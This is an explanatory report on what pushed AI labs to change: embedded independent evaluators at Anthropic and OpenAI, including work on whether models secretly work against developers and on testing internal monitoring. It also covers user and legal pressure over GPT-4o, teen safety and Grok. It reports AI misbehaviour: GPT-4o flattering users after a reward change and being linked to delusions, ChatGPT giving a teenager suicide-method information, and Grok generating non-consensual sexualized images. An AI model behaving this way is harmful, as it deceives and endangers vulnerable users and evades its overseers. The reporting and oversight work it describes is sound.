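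The White House asked for less in its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so a company could comply without letting evaluators work in its offices. The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarising the terms as "press ahead,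 project optimism and police yourselves."

### What the evaluators received

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face about having Hugging Face become an evaluator.

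OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It named four assessors and gave each a limited subject:

- **Apollo Research** is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people there for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It chooses its own priorities within that run.
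- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Promised in September | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's programme |
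|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like at both companies | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, records and staff |
| Scope | At Anthropic, safety practices, incidents and training, on a continuing basis | Risk assessments, on a continuing basis | A fixed subject for each assessor, in pilots lasting weeks or months for Transluce and Apollo |
| Right to publish | At Anthropic, evaluators may publish their findings | METR publishes, with no company veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results on models OpenAI keeps internal |
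| Power to redact | At Anthropic, no editorial control by the company | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

Anthropic has nearly kept its promise on access, but not on redaction. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about the company. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

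Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern for a company that wants everyone to slow down, but a company would also want to hide the same information from competitors for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular passage.

METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. NPR reported that the acceleration assessment also led some people to call for new rules on AI that builds more powerful AI. Evaluators can give lawmakers and campaigners evidence they would not otherwise have, though they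 can't order a lab to do anything.

OpenAI's programme falls further short. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI has not already approved.

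Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours but limits one of the main benefits of working on site. Employees may already be wary of talking, because one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

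OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. In the pilot, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. This already looks useful because it will give the committee's part-time members a source of information about OpenAI's models other than the company's managers.

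### What moved the labs

The Hugging Face attack is most likely the main cause. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons, and NPR reported that Altman made his promise after details of the attack had alarmed the field. The attack also explains why the labs offered this remedy, because the failure happened at a stage of development that outside testers rarely saw. METR had investigated the attack in August, so executives had a recent example of what outsiders could find when a company gave them access.

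The idea of using outside evaluators came before both the attack and the letter. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One of its staff also spent three weeks that spring looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to METR's list of its work. The September promises made this kind of temporary access more permanent, at least at Anthropic.

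The letter's influence is harder to find. Amodei took his title from it and linked to its website, so he plainly wanted readers to connect the two. But he had signed the letter, so citing it doesn't show that it changed his mind. The letter could still have helped by showing him and Altman that hundreds of their employees would welcome slower progress. Before July, an executive might have worried that talk of slowing down would drive ambitious researchers to a rival.

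Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came much closer in time, in the same week as the essay. Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues supported him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The resignation drew intense media coverage of Anthropic. Amodei's detailed plan probably took longer than a few days to write, so the resignation is more likely to have affected the plan's timing than its content.

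Better evidence could settle how much the letter mattered. Emails or drafts might show whether Anthropic began planning for permanent evaluators before 28 July, and whether anyone mentioned the signatures when discussing the plan. Testimony from the people who negotiated with METR would help too. Researchers could also check whether labs where a larger share of staff signed gave evaluators more access. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence, because there are so few labs and their executives also signed.

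Rivalry explains Altman's promise better than the letter does. He matched Amodei's offer on the day it appeared. In the six weeks before that, OpenAI had endorsed the letter but made no such offer. Amodei describes this kind of competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. When job applicants choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This account makes Anthropic look good, but it fits the speed of Altman's reply. It also suggests that individual applicants can influence a lab without signing a letter.

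Companies competing in this way gain more from the announcement than from the details. Anyone could see that OpenAI had matched Anthropic in September, but few people would later compare the rules on interviews and redactions.

The White House accord came 17 days after the two promises, so it can't have caused them, although politicians were already discussing urgent regulation. The accord may have affected how OpenAI carried out its promise. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. Mowshowitz still welcomed the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

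The government has done little of what the employees requested. The accord is a domestic agreement about oversight, not an international effort to control the pace of AI. The closest match may be a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei says the White House has taken steps to establish.

### Whether the leading labs gain

Some critics object to letting the labs set the terms of their own restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters. A limit on every company could make it harder for smaller ones to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure critics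 who suspect that pacing is meant to protect that advantage.

Amodei replies that voluntary steps should lead to law. His November essay proposes legislation with five elements, including compulsory embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit could hurt Anthropic badly, because its business plan relies on AI to do AI research. If Amodei keeps supporting one when Congress writes a bill, that will be better evidence of his motives than an essay. A rule can also both benefit the leading company and make everyone safer.

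Others doubt that evaluators can restrain a lab. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

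METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November suggests that these ties have not silenced it. METR can also hire more people, having announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their findings, but Anthropic agreed to METR's presence voluntarily and no law requires it to continue. Compulsory evaluators would solve this only if the lab could not choose or dismiss them.

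### Antitrust law

Slowing down together could also expose the labs to lawsuits from their customers. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay within days. Customers might argue that the companies' leaders were publicly agreeing to hold back their products.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. If four car makers agreed to delay their new models, buyers would have a strong case. But customers who sued the labs would have to show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs can't get a case to trial merely by pointing out that rivals acted alike. Public statements in favour of the same idea are weaker evidence than a private deal, especially if no company has slowed down. The law also generally protects people, including competitors, who ask the government to act, as the employees did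 in July.

The possibility of a lawsuit could still discourage the labs from discussing safety with each other. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support.

This legal risk may help explain why the labs have made more progress on evaluators than on limiting the pace of development. Anthropic could invite METR into its offices without its rivals' consent, but it would need their agreement to limit the speed of the whole industry, and such an agreement might be illegal.

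## Public outcry over harm to users

A lab can change its own chatbot without its rivals' consent, and often overnight. OpenAI has twice reversed a decision about GPT-4o, long ChatGPT's standard model, within days of users' complaints. It first withdrew an update after users objected that the model now flattered them. It later restored the model itself after users asked for it back, although critics were already linking GPT-4o to delusions and unhealthy dependence.

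### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning more inclined to please users even when this was bad for them. It praised people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Users of X and Reddit began baiting it. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. The exchange appears in *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

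OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For the update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so the company released it.

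Users' public complaints helped end a problem that their private feedback to the company had helped cause. OpenAI says it also relied on internal signals, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this". No court or regulator had publicly demanded the rollback, and it took little effort because the older version was ready to use.

OpenAI also promised to test new versions for sycophancy and to hold back a release over problems with a model's personality. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept these promises. The Journal reported that the restored version was still sycophantic, so the rollback removed only the worst of the sycophancy.

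### Keep4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. A Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, called this "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history". The next day, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025).

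Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted the complaints into ten categories. About 27% of posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Some people had named their chatbot and thought of it as inseparable from GPT-4o, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

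Lai uses Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why these users protested instead of leaving. Users who think their companion exists only in one company's model can't take it to a competitor, so they can only complain. Few posts discussed moving elsewhere.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned private grief into a demand for rights, by searching posts for words about lost choice and words about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. But most of that difference came from 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", 52% of which also mentioned rights. Posts that described the loss in milder terms mentioned rights no more often than posts that didn't mention it at all. People who write "forced" may just tend to argue in terms of rights, so this is weak evidence that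 removing the choice caused the protest to escalate.

The second study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers a much longer period. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. Wu wrote the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one under dispute, to sort the posts.

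About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
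| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including safety mechanisms | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for example by publishing it | 4% |

These percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, using one human coder and five AI models, and agreement was moderate to good. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands. Both studies also count posts rather than people, so a few very active users can make a view look more common than it is. Neither study includes users who were glad the model was removed.

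### When users want the riskier model

The Keep4o campaign, in the third row of the table, was partly a demand for weaker safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to models it considered safer, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o. Keep4o supporters objected, but OpenAI continued, so they could no longer use the model they had won back for some of the conversations they valued most.

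OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presents the company's evidence that the newer model was safer. Clinicians compared answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. They found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model where users showed signs of emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose the test conversations and defined what counted as a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, the differences are large, and they match what critics were reporting.

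The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so it would have appeared in most cases even if it had been no more dangerous than other models. Similarly, Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, but nobody can know what another model would have said to him.

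Even so, the protest was at least partly pressure against a safety decision. A model that makes people feel understood by agreeing with them will win loyal defenders, and some of them may be among those it harms. Boycotters and petitioners in other industries are usually not harmed by a product they have stopped using, but in this case a company that judged public feeling by the loudest complaints would have kept the riskier model. The protesters did have a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI acted, because suddenly removing something that people relied on for emotional support carries its own risks.

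### The retirement that protest did not stop

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users fifteen days, though Altman had promised "plenty of notice". Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in the previous August. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, reports that a petition drew more than 21,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI didn't give way.

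OpenAI (2026) publicly explained the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now had the warmth people missed. The figure was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to paying customers and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat. According to people the Journal interviewed, officials also said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

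Lawyers for people suing OpenAI say their cases forced the company to withdraw the model. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing, and keeping the model available could have added to OpenAI's liability. Legal risk is a plausible reason for the decision, but falling use and the cost of running an old model would also have given OpenAI reason to withdraw it.

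Supporters have since turned their attention to the remaining versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest version available to software developers on 23 October 2026. Two weeks before that date, a campaigner proposed that the company publish the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026, in Chinese). Anyone with suitable computers could then run GPT-4o, but OpenAI could no longer move a distressed user to another model. OpenAI plans to end developers' access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

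### Teenage users

The demand for stronger safeguards came mainly from bereaved parents, including two families who filed lawsuits. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents said ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025).

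| Date | Press, courts and officials | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, and the New York Times reports the case | Character.AI announces links to a suicide hotline and other protections |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed | |
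| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, and the New York Times reports the case | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots | |
| 16 September | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages |
| 29 September | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
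| 13 October | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28–29 October | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 25 November | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle with Garcia and other families, and Kentucky sues it | OpenAI has age prediction running in most markets |
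| June and October 2026 | Florida, then eight more states, sue OpenAI | |

OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. The lawsuit seems to have sped up the company's plans more than it changed them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it had planned to write about the subject after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" led it to write sooner. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, so ChatGPT might first recommend a hotline but many messages later give an answer it shouldn't.

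Under OpenAI's plan, parents could link their account to their child's and receive an alert if the system detected an "acute crisis" (Education Week, 2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware advised OpenAI on the controls, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Both officials were then deciding whether to allow OpenAI's restructuring, so the company had a strong reason to listen.

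Character.AI gave up more but took longer. It made smaller changes for a year after Garcia sued, then barred everyone under 18 from its main feature. The company said news reports and questions from regulators had influenced the decision. The senators introduced their bill the day before, too late to have prompted the ban, but the company could see that legislation was coming. The loss was also limited, since minors made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive.

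All these measures, including Character.AI's ban, depend on knowing which users are children. Experts told Consumer Reports that teenagers can get around OpenAI's controls by opening a second account or using ChatGPT without logging in. Age prediction should catch some of them, because it estimates age from behaviour instead of trusting a birth date, but it will also mistake some adults for children and miss some children.

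In October 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI's controls appeared, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates products for families, tested them. It found that ChatGPT's safeguards had improved but still rated it "High Risk" for teenagers and advised against their using it for mental health support. Common Sense Media had helped OpenAI develop the controls, so it had some reason to be generous, which makes the poor rating more convincing. OpenAI later introduced a version called ChatGPT for Teens. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media said it was still testing that version and warned that parental controls don't help most families because parents don't understand or adopt them.

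Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry. The suits came too late to have caused any of the 2025 changes, but they could determine whether OpenAI keeps those changes.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025 users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok publicly posted the resulting images, which showed real women and some children in bikinis or underwear. On 2 January Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis.

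The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't see users' prompts, so the total includes images of invented people and of people who had consented. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people who hadn't consented, there would be a great many victims.

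The people in these pictures had very little leverage as customers. A woman who left X in protest could not stop other users from uploading her photograph. Musk at first responded to some of the images with laughing emojis.

Governments responded almost immediately. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January, and India gave X 72 hours to act. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted the company on 5 January. On 9 January xAI limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered the feature for free. The British prime minister's office complained that the restriction turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

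Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

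Reuters then tested the restrictions. Nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to the Grok chatbot, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

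Reuters did find that Grok's public account was no longer posting such images in large numbers. The restrictions therefore reduced the public humiliation, which was also what embarrassed xAI, but people could still make the pictures privately with the chatbot. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, had restored access before Reuters published its results in February.

### Complaints without a lawsuit or regulator

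Only the two reversals over GPT-4o in 2025 came without visible legal pressure. In both, paying customers were among those complaining, and OpenAI could satisfy them by restoring an older model. Complaints alone produced no comparable change for teenagers or for the people in Grok's pictures, but lawsuits and regulators arrived so quickly in those cases that nobody can know what the companies would have done without them. Journalists also helped bring in the regulators, so outcry and legal pressure weren't really separate causes.

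The Keep4o protest had one lasting effect that no court ordered. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" in the same announcement. Users will get what they liked about GPT-4o at less risk if OpenAI can make a model warm without making it agree with everything. Otherwise, the protest may have brought back some of the problem in a newer model.

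Outsiders can check a chatbot's behavior more easily than a military contract, because anyone can open an account and see how the chatbot answers. But they can't see how often real conversations go wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about a million people based on the 700 million weekly users it had that August. Only OpenAI has the conversations that would show whether the number has since fallen.
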